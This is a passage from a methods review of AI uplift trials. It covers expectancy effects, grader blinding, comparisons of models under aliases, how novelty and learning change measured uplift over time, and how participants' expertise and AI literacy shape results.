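| Kloft and colleagues | 64, of whom 58 for performance | 142 of 200 letters, averaging estimates before and after; 130 without | 90.1% correct in 604 ms; 89.4% in 611 ms without |
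| *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* | 28 | 5.6 on a 7-point scale; 3.6 without | 5.57 and 5.60 bits per second; 5.54 without |

Expectations rose in all four experiments, but objective performance improved detectably in only one. These results conflict less than they seem to. The speed gain that Kloft and colleagues detected was about 1%, and throughput in the mouse study was 0.5% to 1% higher with the sham AI. The mouse study was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it would probably have missed a real gain that small. The second puzzle experiment was also imprecise, as its reported test result implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −5 to +6 percentage points.

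Even an effect at the top of that range would explain little of the 26 to 44 points that the apprentices in Brosch's trial gained from ChatGPT, but it could explain all of a 5-point uplift.

Research on other supposed aids to thinking is similarly mixed. *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement* mentions an experiment in which students thought a screen was flashing the answers to a knowledge test too quickly for them to notice. The screen showed no answers, but the students scored higher. This resembles having a chatbot more than an adaptive puzzle does, because the students believed they had access to knowledge they lacked. In another experiment, a sound that supposedly helped or harmed thinking strongly affected how well people thought they did, but not how well they actually did.

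Expectations can also affect the control arm. In *Beyond expectations* (2026), an online experiment with older adults, a positive suggestion made people expect and perceive an improvement but didn't improve their scores. A negative suggestion did affect performance, which is called a nocebo effect. Controls in an uplift trial aren't told that something will harm them, but they may expect to do badly without a tool that others have, and this would inflate the measured uplift just as losing heart does. The first puzzle experiment showed no clear sign of this, since its controls solved about as many puzzles as everyone else despite knowing that other people were supposedly getting an adaptive system. But controls in an uplift trial miss out on a source of answers, not just an adjustment of difficulty.

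The sham-AI experiments don't capture how expectations affect a real conversation. Participants couldn't ask the sham systems questions, so believing in them could only change effort and attention. Someone who expects a lot from a real chatbot may ask it harder questions and keep going after a bad reply, and get better help as a result. In an experiment described in Scientific American, everyone used the same chatbot but heard different things about its motives. People who expected it to be caring reported having more positive conversations than people who expected bad intentions. High expectations can also make people careless. *The placebo effect of human augmentation* (Villa, 2023) found that people took more risks when they expected a sham technology to enhance their abilities. A chatbot user with the same confidence might stop checking the answers.

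### Bias, or part of the effect?

Researchers disagree about whether an expectancy effect makes an estimate wrong. Robin Welsch, who worked on both the puzzle and the letter experiments, concluded in Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* that many studies may have been "skewed in favor of AI systems". The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed treated it more as a choice. A researcher can try to remove behaviour that stems from expectations as a distortion, or accept it as a normal part of using AI, since people outside the laboratory also know when they have it.

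The invented trial from the discussion of demand effects, in which the treatment arm averaged 62 points and the control arm 54, shows why this choice matters. Suppose researchers could also observe people who had help without knowing it and people who mistakenly thought they had help.

| | Believes an AI is helping | Believes no AI is helping |
|---|---|---|
| An AI is helping | 62 | 59 |
| No AI is helping | 56 | 54 |

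An ordinary uplift trial compares only people who knowingly have the model (62) with people who know they have no help (54), a difference of 8 points. With belief held constant, the model adds 6 points (62 − 56) among people who believe they have help and 5 points (59 − 54) among people who don't. A sham-AI experiment compares people who wrongly believe they have help (56) with people who know they have none (54).

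An employer deciding whether to buy licences needs the 8-point figure, because the staff will know they have the software. So does a developer worried about misuse, because someone planning an attack with a chatbot would know they were using it. For both, blinding the participants would remove the effect of that knowledge, which belongs in the estimate. Someone who wants to know how much of the gain comes from the model's answers, perhaps to predict what a better model would add, needs the 5-point or the 6-point figure.

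An unblinded trial is a good forecast of real use only if its participants' expectations resemble those of people outside it. Telling participants that the model is the most capable ever built will raise hopes that an ordinary user may not have, and giving them a long list of its known failures may lower them. If two studies introduce the same model differently, their results may differ for that reason alone. Researchers should publish exactly what they told participants about the AI and, before participants start, measure what they expect from it.

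Hlynsson and colleagues filled all four cells of such a table, with a human therapist in place of "no AI". They randomly assigned 263 adults with social anxiety to six arms of a nine-week online course. In four arms, participants got weekly written feedback on their exercises, either from a therapist or from an AI whose messages a psychologist checked. The researchers told half of the participants with each kind of feedback its true source and misled the other half. The other two arms were self-help and a waiting list.

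Before the course, 74% of people rated human feedback as more credible than AI feedback, so expectations don't always favour AI. But what participants were told about the feedback's source changed their final symptom scores by only 0.7 points on a 68-point scale, with a confidence interval from −5.5 to 4.1. The trial stopped early, with little more than half of the planned 480 participants, so a modest effect is still possible. The deception was possible because participants received one message a week and never talked to the AI directly. They had also agreed in advance that the researchers might mislead them.

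### When graders recognise AI writing

Biased grading is harder to justify than expectancy effects among participants. If a grader gives an answer extra marks because it sounds like a chatbot, the participant's score rises even though they have not become any better at the task.

Removing names and arm labels may not be enough to blind graders. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that answers written with AI were about 38 words longer and 22 percentage points more likely to include lists of steps. A grader who has read a few dozen answers could start to guess which arm each one came from.

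The bias could go either way. Long, orderly answers can look more competent than they are, which would inflate the uplift, but a grader who dislikes AI writing may mark it down. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a study of advice on mental health problems in which people rated human replies higher once they knew who had written them, while ratings of ChatGPT's replies hardly changed. If graders worked out which answers were AI-assisted and reacted the same way, the AI would look less useful.

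Rewarding graders for agreement encourages consistency, but it doesn't protect against a bias they share. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), graders with a master's degree or a doctorate scored essays without knowing the writer's condition. Three or four people graded each essay, and they had a better chance of a bonus if their scores resembled those of the others. One of their five criteria was style and clarity, where a chatbot's influence would be easiest to see. If all the graders find polished prose impressive, they will overrate it consistently.

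The safest remedy is to measure an outcome that doesn't depend on writing, such as whether a program passes its tests or a laboratory sample contains the right product. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), couriers also delivered samples under coded labels to staff who didn't know which study arm each came from. Multiple-choice questions don't depend on writing either, though they are often further from the real task.

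Automatic scoring of written answers is less secure, because a language model used as a grader may give higher scores to text that resembles its own. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) used AI-assisted grading, and the research team then hired an outside researcher to build three alternative procedures. He had the participants' answers but didn't know their treatment status or education group, and he hadn't seen the team's detailed grading guidelines. This is a good test of whether the results depend on one team's prompts. But all three alternatives also relied on language models, so a bias common to such models could affect every version.

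When people must grade prose, researchers can first rewrite all the answers in one style or reduce each to a plain list of its claims and steps. The rewriting may repair a muddled answer or drop a useful detail, so a second person who doesn't know which arm each answer came from should compare the versions, and graders should score some answers in both forms. Scoring both forms also lets researchers measure the bias from style. Suppose the control answers in the invented trial average 54 points as written and 57 after someone rewrites them in a chatbot's style without changing their content. Style alone then adds about 3 points, which could be a large part of the 8-point uplift. But if the task is to write something for readers, better style is a real benefit and should stay in the score.

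Researchers can also ask graders to guess which arm each answer came from. With two equally large arms, random guesses would be right about half the time, so a much higher rate means the blinding has partly failed. The guesses can be hard to interpret, because a grader may pick the AI arm just because the answer is good. It helps to ask graders how confident they are and what gave the arm away, since a remark about formatting is more worrying than one about a correct diagnosis.

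Hlynsson and colleagues asked participants a similar question at the end of the course, on a scale from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human). Among participants told that a human wrote their feedback, the average was 58 when this was true and 35 when an AI had written it. The model had instructions to match the therapists' style, but participants could still partly tell the difference. Since they answered after treatment, some may have judged the source by how much better they felt.

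### Comparing two models under aliases

Participants can be blinded when both arms have AI. METR's pilot, for example, compared people using Fable 5 with people using Opus 4.6. In a comparison like this, researchers can put both models behind the same interface and call them "A" and "B". Participants then know they have an AI, but not whether it is the newer one, so a model's reputation can't raise or lower the result.

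*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) used this method to compare answers from four systems. For each question, the researchers drew two of the systems at random and showed their answers in an identical layout, in random order. The systems' identities also stayed hidden during the analysis. They treated ratings of answers with citations as secondary, because the choice and style of sources could reveal which system had written an answer.

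Participants who use the models themselves have more clues to a model's identity, such as response speed, recurring phrases or the kinds of request it refuses. They can also ask the model its name, so researchers need to block or disguise the answer. Other information can influence ratings even if the names stay hidden. In *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), people used two systems for choosing a language model without knowing which was which, but they saw what each had cost before they rated the model it had picked. Their ratings may therefore partly reflect price.

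An aliased comparison can't show what it is worth to have AI at all. If Y(A) and Y(B) are a person's results with the two models, and Y(0) is the result without AI, the difference between the two uplifts is:

[Y(A) − Y(0)] − [Y(B) − Y(0)] = Y(A) − Y(B)

Comparing two AI models doesn't show whether either one helps, because the difference between their scores doesn't depend on how people would do without AI. If people average 62 points with model A and 58 with model B, A is 4 points better. Without AI they might have scored 20, in which case both models help a lot, or 65, in which case both make people do worse. A third arm without AI would show which is true, but the people in it would know they had no AI, so that comparison wouldn't be blinded.

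## Does the effect of AI help fade or grow with use?

Many uplift trials measure results within hours or days of giving people a tool, while it is still unfamiliar. Some people use a chatbot more, or work harder with it, because it is new, and this novelty effect fades. People also get more out of the chatbot as they learn which tasks to give it, how to phrase a request and when to check an answer. Novelty usually makes an early estimate of uplift too high, while inexperience makes it too low, and both affect the same people at the same time.

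In 1983, the education researcher Richard Clark reviewed studies that compared new teaching media, such as computers, with ordinary lessons. He concluded that media don't influence learning under any conditions. He attributed the gains in these studies to other changes, such as a better teaching method, and to the extra attention pupils pay to an unfamiliar machine, which fades as they get used to it. His general claim is hard to apply to a chatbot, which composes explanations itself instead of just delivering a teacher's lesson. But his warning about novelty still holds, because a two-hour trial can't show whether students' extra attention will last a school year.

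### Early effects on websites

Software companies have studied the problem with far more data. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes A/B tests at Microsoft, which are randomized trials of product changes. It distinguishes novelty, where people's desire to use new technology wears off, from primacy, where their engagement grows as they adopt it.

Microsoft tested a change to a button on the msn.com home page so that it opened the Mail app instead of Outlook.com. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button next to it by 27%, but the increase for the changed button shrank rapidly from day to day. The team believes that some confused users kept clicking because they expected the old page, and that some may have tried the neighbouring button to see whether it still worked. Microsoft stopped the test early. Counts of chatbot queries can be misread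 in the same way, because people who get a bad answer may ask again.

An early effect can also be misleadingly negative. Another Microsoft test, with about 300,000 users per arm, showed people a special page after an app update. Views of the regular page fell by 5.1% in the first three days, but by the third week the drop was 1.2%, too small to distinguish from zero.

*Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018), which draws on thousands of such tests, lists the kinds most prone to novelty effects, including tests of notifications and of big changes that users explore in the first few days. Introducing a chatbot to a workplace that never had one is surely a big change.

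### A simple model of the two processes

One way to combine novelty and learning is to add them to a long-run effect:

effect(t) = long-run effect + N·exp(−t/a) − L·exp(−t/b)

Here t is the time since a person got the tool, N is the boost from novelty on the first day, and L is the loss from inexperience on the first day. The boost shrinks by 63% of its remaining size every a weeks, and the loss shrinks by the same proportion every b weeks, so both approach zero.

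Suppose an AI tool eventually raises output by 10%. At first, novelty adds 10 points and inexperience subtracts 15. The novelty effect fades quickly (a = 2 weeks), and the inexperience effect fades slowly (b = 8 weeks). The last column shows a rival tool that requires no learning. Its long-run effect is 2%, and novelty initially adds 3 points, which fade with a = 1 week.

| Week | Boost from novelty | Cost of inexperience | Effect of the tool | Effect of the rival tool |
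|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 11.7 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 1.4 | 9.1 | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| 8 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| 26 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 9.4% | 2.0% |

The first tool's effect is 5% on day one, about 2% at week 4, and above 9% by week 26. It is lowest after about two and a half weeks, when most of the novelty has gone and most of the learning is still to come. Researchers who measure it only on day one and at week 4 could easily conclude that the benefit was mostly novelty.

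During the first four weeks, the effects of the two tools never differ by more than half a percentage point, so a trial of ordinary size couldn't tell them apart. After six months, one effect is almost five times as large as the other. Fitting a curve to one month of data and extending it to six months would be little better than guessing. Averaging over all the weeks of a longer study also gives the wrong effect for an experienced user. In this example, the 26-week average is 6.3%.

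Real effects may not follow smooth curves, and some people never learn to use a tool well. The long-run effect can also change because the model behind the tool may improve.

### What studies over weeks and months have found

Few studies follow the same people for long enough to check whether the effect of AI help fades or grows. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* that users also customise tools, repurpose them for unintended tasks, or abandon them, none of which can be captured in one session.

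The longest of the recent studies, *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026), surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. In each round, 84% of respondents said that AI had made them more productive. Of the 95, 77% gave the same rating both times, 14% gave a lower one the second time, and 9% gave a higher one.

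The five-step rating, from "much worse" to "much better", could miss a decline in this apparently stable benefit. An engineer whose gain fell from 30% to 10% could truthfully tick "somewhat better" both times. People also misjudge their own speed. Vella and Blincoe mention a trial in which developers took 19% longer with AI but believed that it had cut their time by 20%. Everyone in the survey already used an assistant when it began, so much of the novelty may have worn off before the first questionnaire.

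However, the share of engineers who said AI had worsened their concentration, their mental effort or the feedback they get while working rose from 14% to 27%. 82% of the 95 engineers also switched to a different combination of tools, and the average number of tools per person rose from 1.9 to 2.9. The steady rating therefore describes "AI assistants" in general, during a period when most engineers changed which ones they used.

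*Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured performance every day for four weeks. The AI motivated people instead of doing any work for them. Before exercising, people in the AI group watched a video of a fitter person with their own face doing wall-sits and crunches. The control group only followed instructions. The study began with 31 people, 18 of whom had already taken part in a one-week version.

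Interest in the exercises rose sharply in the video group, peaked around days 5 to 7 and then fell towards the control group's level. In the last week, the video group's improvement over its own first day was still 31 percentage points larger than the control group's for wall-sits, and 28 points larger for crunches. The video group improved faster at first, but this advantage in speed shrank after about two weeks until both groups were improving at roughly the same rate. He and colleagues describe this as a shrinking marginal benefit, meaning that each further day with the video added less. The estimated gap between the groups was about 13 points larger in the last week than in the first, so the overall effect had not worn off, but the uncertainty is large. For wall-sits, the 95% interval for that change runs from about −17 to +43 points.

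*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. A Singaporean chatbot company randomly assigned 9,586 new users to either a warm, engaging persona or a concise, neutral one for 18 days, using the same underlying model for both. The table shows how much more active users with the warm persona were than users with the neutral one in each six-day period.

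| Measure | Days 1–6 | Days 7–12 | Days 13–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | +3.4% | +25.4% | +30.4% |
| Total time in sessions | +9.3% | +6.4% | +2.6% |
| Exchanges with the chatbot | +16.2% | +56.0% | +47.9% |
| Files created | +9.2% | +19.1% | +21.4% |

The effect appears to grow when measured by sessions but fade when measured by time. The growth in sessions is uncertain, since both later figures are significantly higher than the first only at the 10% level. The changes in files created are compatible with no trend.

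Percentages can also mislead when most people stop using a product. Users in this experiment averaged only 1.7 sessions in 18 days. If controls averaged 1.2 sessions in the first period and 0.2 in the last (invented figures), a 3.4% increase would be 0.04 extra sessions per person and a 30.4% increase would be 0.06. The relative effect would have grown ninefold, but the number of extra sessions per person would have risen by only 0.02. These are also all measures of how much people used the chatbot, which may have little to do with how much it helped them.

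### Short and long studies in education

In April 2026, a journal retracted a meta-analysis that had seemed to show how ChatGPT's effect on learning changes with length of use. The paper, published in May 2025, combined the results of many studies and reported a large positive effect. According to Riedman, in *Retracted study claimed ChatGPT helps students learn*, it found the strongest effect at four to eight weeks of use, and it had over 500,000 reads and about 280 citations in roughly a year. The *Retraction Note* cites discrepancies in the analysis that undermined the editor's confidence in its conclusions, and adds that the authors did not respond to correspondence about the retraction.

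The four-to-eight-week figure should therefore not count as evidence. Even with a sound meta-analysis, it would be hard to tell whether the effect fades or grows with use, because studies of different lengths usually differ in many other ways. A one-day trial may test a single skill in a laboratory, while a one-term trial covers a whole course with a teacher who chose to take part.

Surveys that compare new users with experienced ones have a similar weakness. In *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026), students who had used AI for longer reported greater gains in academic performance, while reported gains in efficiency were high regardless of how long they had used it. The paper includes a caution that it compares subgroups and doesn't measure change over time. Students with more than three years of experience took up AI very early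 and kept using it, so they were probably more enthusiastic about it than average from the start.

A randomized trial gives better evidence on a narrower question, whether learning from a single session lasts. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay with or without AI, then took tests without it. AI access raised scores immediately, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. The experiment randomly assigned access to AI but not how students used it, so those who chose to use it as a tutor might have remembered more anyway. Still, the result suggests that part of what looks like fading novelty may depend on how people use AI.

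### Other reasons for an effect to change

If the provider updates the model during a study lasting several months, the measured effect can rise or fall even when novelty and users' skill with the tool stay the same. Paskov and colleagues note that this risk increases with the length of the study, so it is greatest in the studies best suited to measuring learning. If the new version refuses more requests, the effect drops, which looks like fading novelty. If the new version is better, the effect rises, which looks like learning.

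Dropout can also make the effect appear to grow or fade. Suppose 100 people get an AI tool, which raises output by 12% for half of them and does nothing for the rest. The average gain is 6%. If 40 of the people it didn't help stop using it and researchers measure only the 60 who continue, the average gain becomes 10%, although nobody has improved. Average use across all 100 people falls, so researchers who look only at activity logs would see a fading effect. Sadeghi and colleagues warn of a related problem with graphs that plot an effect against days of use, because the people with the most days are the most loyal users.

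Both of the smaller longitudinal studies looked for this problem. In the fitness experiment, only 15 of 31 people were still active at the end, and dropout rates were similar in both groups. The controls who stayed had started out more interested in the exercises than the controls who left, which, if anything, makes the video's advantage harder to detect. Vella and Blincoe found no significant differences between engineers who answered the second survey and those who didn't, but they compared them on characteristics such as gender, role and country, not on how much they liked AI at the start, which matters most here. They also excluded respondents who had stopped using AI by the second survey. There were only four, but disappointed engineers may not have replied at all.

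People may also lose skill because they rely on AI. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analysed 3.2 million interactions over ten years on ALEKS, an online mathematics course. They compared word problems, which a student can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that involve an interactive graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time on the word problems fell by 26.9% among college students and 31.3% among high-school students, but didn't measurably change among fifth graders. Students also appeared to learn less. This wasn't a randomized trial, and it tracks a population instead of individuals, but it shows that a researcher who recorded only time on task would see a speed-up that grew every quarter and could miss any loss of learning.

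Loss of skill can raise or lower measured uplift, depending on the comparison. A programmer might score 60 alone and 70 with AI, an uplift of 10 points. After six months of heavy reliance on AI, the same programmer might score 50 alone and 68 with AI. The uplift is now 18 points when measured against the programmer's own unaided score, but 8 points when measured against a control group that still scores 60. It grew in the first comparison only because the programmer got worse without AI.

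### Designs that tell the causes apart

Researchers should start by measuring the effect repeatedly, and several measurements are much better than two. In the model above, measuring only at weeks 0 and 8 would give 5.0% and 4.7%, and it would look as if nothing had happened in between. Each round needs fresh tasks of equal difficulty, which researchers can check by randomly varying which set of tasks people get first. Both arms should do some tasks without AI, to reveal any loss of skill. Researchers should also keep measuring people who stop using the tool and count them in the arm they were randomly assigned to. It also helps to ask participants what they think of the AI, since enthusiasm can change independently of performance. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, for example, participants' belief in AI's usefulness fell over eight weeks.

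With repeated measurements, Sadeghi and colleagues estimate the change in an effect by a method called difference-in-differences:

change in effect = (T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

T and C are the average scores of the treatment and control arms in an early period (1) and a later one (2). Subtracting the control arm's change removes anything that affects both arms equally, such as practice at the task. It doesn't remove things that change the treatment's effect. In website tests, these are mostly things like the day of the week, and the results of a test launched at a weekend can closely resemble a novelty effect. Sadeghi and colleagues consider large distortions of this kind rare. In AI studies, however, model updates are a common source of them.

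A late cohort of new users solves much of this problem. Researchers randomly assign people to get AI at the start, after, say, 12 weeks, or never (the controls). The scores below are invented.

| Group | Week 0 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|
| AI from week 0 | 63 | 72 |
| AI from week 12 | 60 | 68 |
| No AI | 60 | 62 |

The effect for the early group grows from 3 points to 10, a difference-in-differences of 7 points: (72 − 63) − (62 − 60). But people who start in week 12 gain 6 points on their first day (68 − 62), while the early group gained only 3 on theirs. The 3 additional points can't come from practice during the study and probably reflect a better model or skills picked up elsewhere. The remaining 4 points (72 − 68) are the difference between experienced users and beginners who have the same model in the same week, so they measure the net effect of 12 weeks of use. If newcomers have learned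 tricks from colleagues in the early group, the real effect of practice is larger than 4.

Those 4 points still combine learning with fading novelty. Researchers can help separate the two by giving a random half of each starting group thorough practice on unrelated tasks, which should reduce the loss from inexperience while preserving much of the novelty in the real work. In the model above, reducing that loss from 15 points to 5 would raise the day-one effect to 15%, before it fell to about 8% at week 4. That drop would show the effect of novelty, although the training itself may remove some of that novelty.

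The main drawback of late cohorts is that they divide the sample into smaller groups. The median study size in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues was 110 people. If a study of that size were split into three equal groups, the difference between experienced users and newcomers would have a margin of error of about 0.46 standard deviations. Difference-in-differences with two groups would have a margin of about 0.37 if each person's scores in the two periods correlate at 0.5. Longer series of cohorts are even less precise. When Sadeghi and colleagues simulated a 14-day test, the standard error for the speed of fading was about 40 times as large with staggered cohorts as with difference-in-differences. Late cohorts therefore make most sense in large studies, or at firms that already plan to introduce a tool in phases.

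In smaller studies, controlling the model version is easier than estimating the effect of updates. Some experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed want providers to use explicit version numbers and guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study. If that isn't possible, researchers can run the same test questions through the model every week and record when its answers change. The drawback of a fixed version is that a six-month study ends with an estimate for a model that many users have already stopped using. Researchers with enough participants could keep one treatment group on the original version, give another the updates, and compare the two groups to see how much the updates added.

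## How much does the result depend on who takes part?

Two trials can test the same model on the same tasks and still get different results because their participants differ. Participants can differ in subject expertise, which is what they know about the task, and in AI literacy, which is their skill in prompting a model, checking its output and applying it. A researcher at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who has never used generative AI will probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning about it.

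Someone can be good at answering questions alone but not with AI, or the reverse. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People worked alone first, then with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation between their ability alone and their ability with AI was only 0.34, where 1 would mean that one perfectly predicts the other. The true figure may be higher, because most people answered just three questions alone, too few to measure their ability precisely. Among those who answered six, the correlation was 0.64.

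In Riedl and Weidmann's statistical model, one unit of solo ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7 when people work alone and by 1.6 when they have AI. Among people with equal solo ability, being one standard deviation better at working with AI multiplies the odds with AI by 1.9. The table applies these figures to a question that an average person answers correctly 50% of the time alone and 80% of the time with AI.

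| Person | Alone | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in both skills | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| One unit better alone | 73% | 86% | 13 points |
| One standard deviation better with AI | 50% | 88% | 38 points |
| One standard deviation worse with AI | 50% | 68% | 18 points |

A trial that recruited mostly strong solo performers would therefore find less than half the uplift, partly because they have less room to improve. Riedl and Weidmann conclude that AI narrows the gap between weak and strong performers by 59%, but that figure is the reduction in variance. In standard deviations, the gap narrows by about 35%.

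They also used language models to rate how well people's prompts accounted for the information the AI had and what it still needed. The ratings predicted how well people performed with AI but not how well they performed without it. This doesn't establish that thinking about what information the AI has improves results, because a well-written prompt could receive a high rating and get a good answer whatever its author was thinking.

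### What people do with the answers

A simple formula shows how both skills affect the result:

accuracy with AI = a·k + (1 − a)·r

Here, a is the chance that the AI offers this user the right answer, and k and r are the chances that the user ends up right with and without that offer. AI literacy mainly raises a and k. Subject expertise can raise all three, because experts know what to ask, recognise a good answer and can complete a partial one.

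A novice who gets 20% of cases right alone might have a = 60%, k = 70% and r = 5%. With AI, the novice would get 44% right, an uplift of 24 points. An expert who gets 75% right alone might have a = 80%, k = 95% and r = 50%, and would get 86% right with AI, an uplift of 11 points. If the expert distrusts the AI and k falls to 80%, accuracy drops to 74% and the uplift disappears.

In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, members of the public missed much of the help the models could have given. They often left out information the models needed, and they included at most about half of the correct suggestions they received in their final answers. The models' replies included an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, 34% of them correct. Participants listed 1.3 conditions, 39% of them correct, so they were barely better than chance at choosing the correct suggestions. Some also limited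 the help they could get by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The models were inconsistent too. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Specialists also ignore good advice. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 clinicians, three quarters of them kidney specialists. Those in the AI arm answered, saw a suggestion from GPT-5, and could then revise their answer. Their top three diagnoses included the correct one in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for the controls. But when their first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right, they corrected it in only 85 of 178 cases.

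Clinicians in the AI arm were right in only 25.4% of cases before they saw the suggestion, well below the controls. Chance may explain this, but they may also have put less effort into their first answer because they knew help was coming. The 32-point improvement within the AI arm therefore probably overstates the uplift, and the 20-point difference between the arms is the better estimate.

Bentegeac and colleagues also report that only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after the clinician saw a wrong suggestion. The 69 appear to be all the initially correct answers in the AI arm, including those where GPT-5's suggestion was also correct, so the risk that a wrong suggestion makes a correct answer wrong is probably higher than one in 69.

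Subject training may offer some protection against wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, the odds of following the AI into error were about a tenth as high among the more highly trained residents. With so few people, the size of that effect is very uncertain. Training in AI doesn't seem to be enough on its own. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which doctors with 20 hours of AI training received either sound or partly erroneous advice. The erroneous advice still misled them, according to a review by Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*

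### Better than the person, worse than the model

Comparing people who have AI with the AI alone shows whether the person adds anything. A person with AI can do better than a person without it but worse than the AI alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of which used older kinds of AI that don't generate text or images. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

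The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Where people were better, the pair outperformed both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations. One set of experiments used the same interface and participant pool for two tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, accuracy was 55% for people alone, 73% for the AI and 69% for the pair. In identifying birds, it was 81% for people alone, 73% for the AI and 90% for the pair. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

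The formula above suggests another reason. If users get the same answers from the AI as it gives alone, the pair beats the AI only when the errors users correct, (1 − a)·r, outnumber the right answers they lose, a·(1 − k). Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and users lose one in 20 of its right answers. They would have to correct 95% of its errors to match the AI alone. As models improve, it becomes harder for a person to add anything on tasks the model can complete alone.

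Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the data. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone. Only 171 of the results included AI alone, and the team checked just 30 papers at each stage. Both meta-analyses may also slightly exaggerate the shortfall, because the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have been inflated by chance.

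In the newer data, crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay, benefited less from AI than other participants, whereas the 2024 meta-analysis had found no significant difference between types of participant. The cause is unclear because studies with crowdworkers also tend to use different tasks. Still, a result from crowdworkers may understate what other people would gain.

Many of these experiments tested beginners who had no way of learning when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and finds that most experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. Human–AI pairs did somewhat better in the studies that gave such feedback, though the evidence is tentative.

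Trials with doctors usually show the same shortfall. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 barely changed doctors' scores. This is one of several randomized trials of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, although Sánchez calls it the only one. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways for doctors to work with a version of GPT-4 that had been instructed to support collaboration. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues) tested GPT-4o with doctors in Pakistan. The table compares these trials with the kidney trial and with the rheumatology trial by Roemer and colleagues.

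| Trial | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | With AI, compared with the better of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | −16 points |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% | −8 and −5 points |
| Qazi and colleagues | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% | −11.5 points |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | −19.6 points |
| Roemer and colleagues | 32.4% | 77.5% | 71.6% | +5.9 points |

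The exception is the rheumatology trial, in which students pasted the full case into a ready-made prompt. Riedl and Weidmann also found that people using GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone.

The AI-alone score shows how much help a more skilled user might get, but it can make the model look better than it is. In medical studies, researchers usually give the model a complete, orderly description written by a doctor, whereas a patient has to decide which symptoms to mention. Standalone models have outscored AI-assisted novices on written biology problems, but a chatbot can't do laboratory work. For tasks that need a person, the comparison with a person working without AI matters most.

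### Stand-ins for people who can't be recruited

Researchers can't recruit terrorists for a misuse study, so they use students, professionals or subject experts. This proxy population is useful only if it responds to AI in roughly the same way as the people it represents. Researchers sometimes use proxies in harmless research too, to save money. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had studied law students because practising lawyers were too expensive.

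A student on an hourly wage may give up after a frustrating week, while a determined attacker might continue for a year. A trial with students could therefore understate or overstate the uplift for an attacker. Over a year, the attacker might find the same information without AI, in which case AI would save time but add little to the chance of success. A participant who persists only while progress is quick may depend on AI more. The attacker can also post questions on forums, buy equipment or find accomplices, all of which a trial may forbid.

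Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn against treating different kinds of attacker alike. They expect lone attackers to gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while an organised group can pool its members' skills and equipment to use that information. A trial in which everyone works alone can't measure what such a group would gain.

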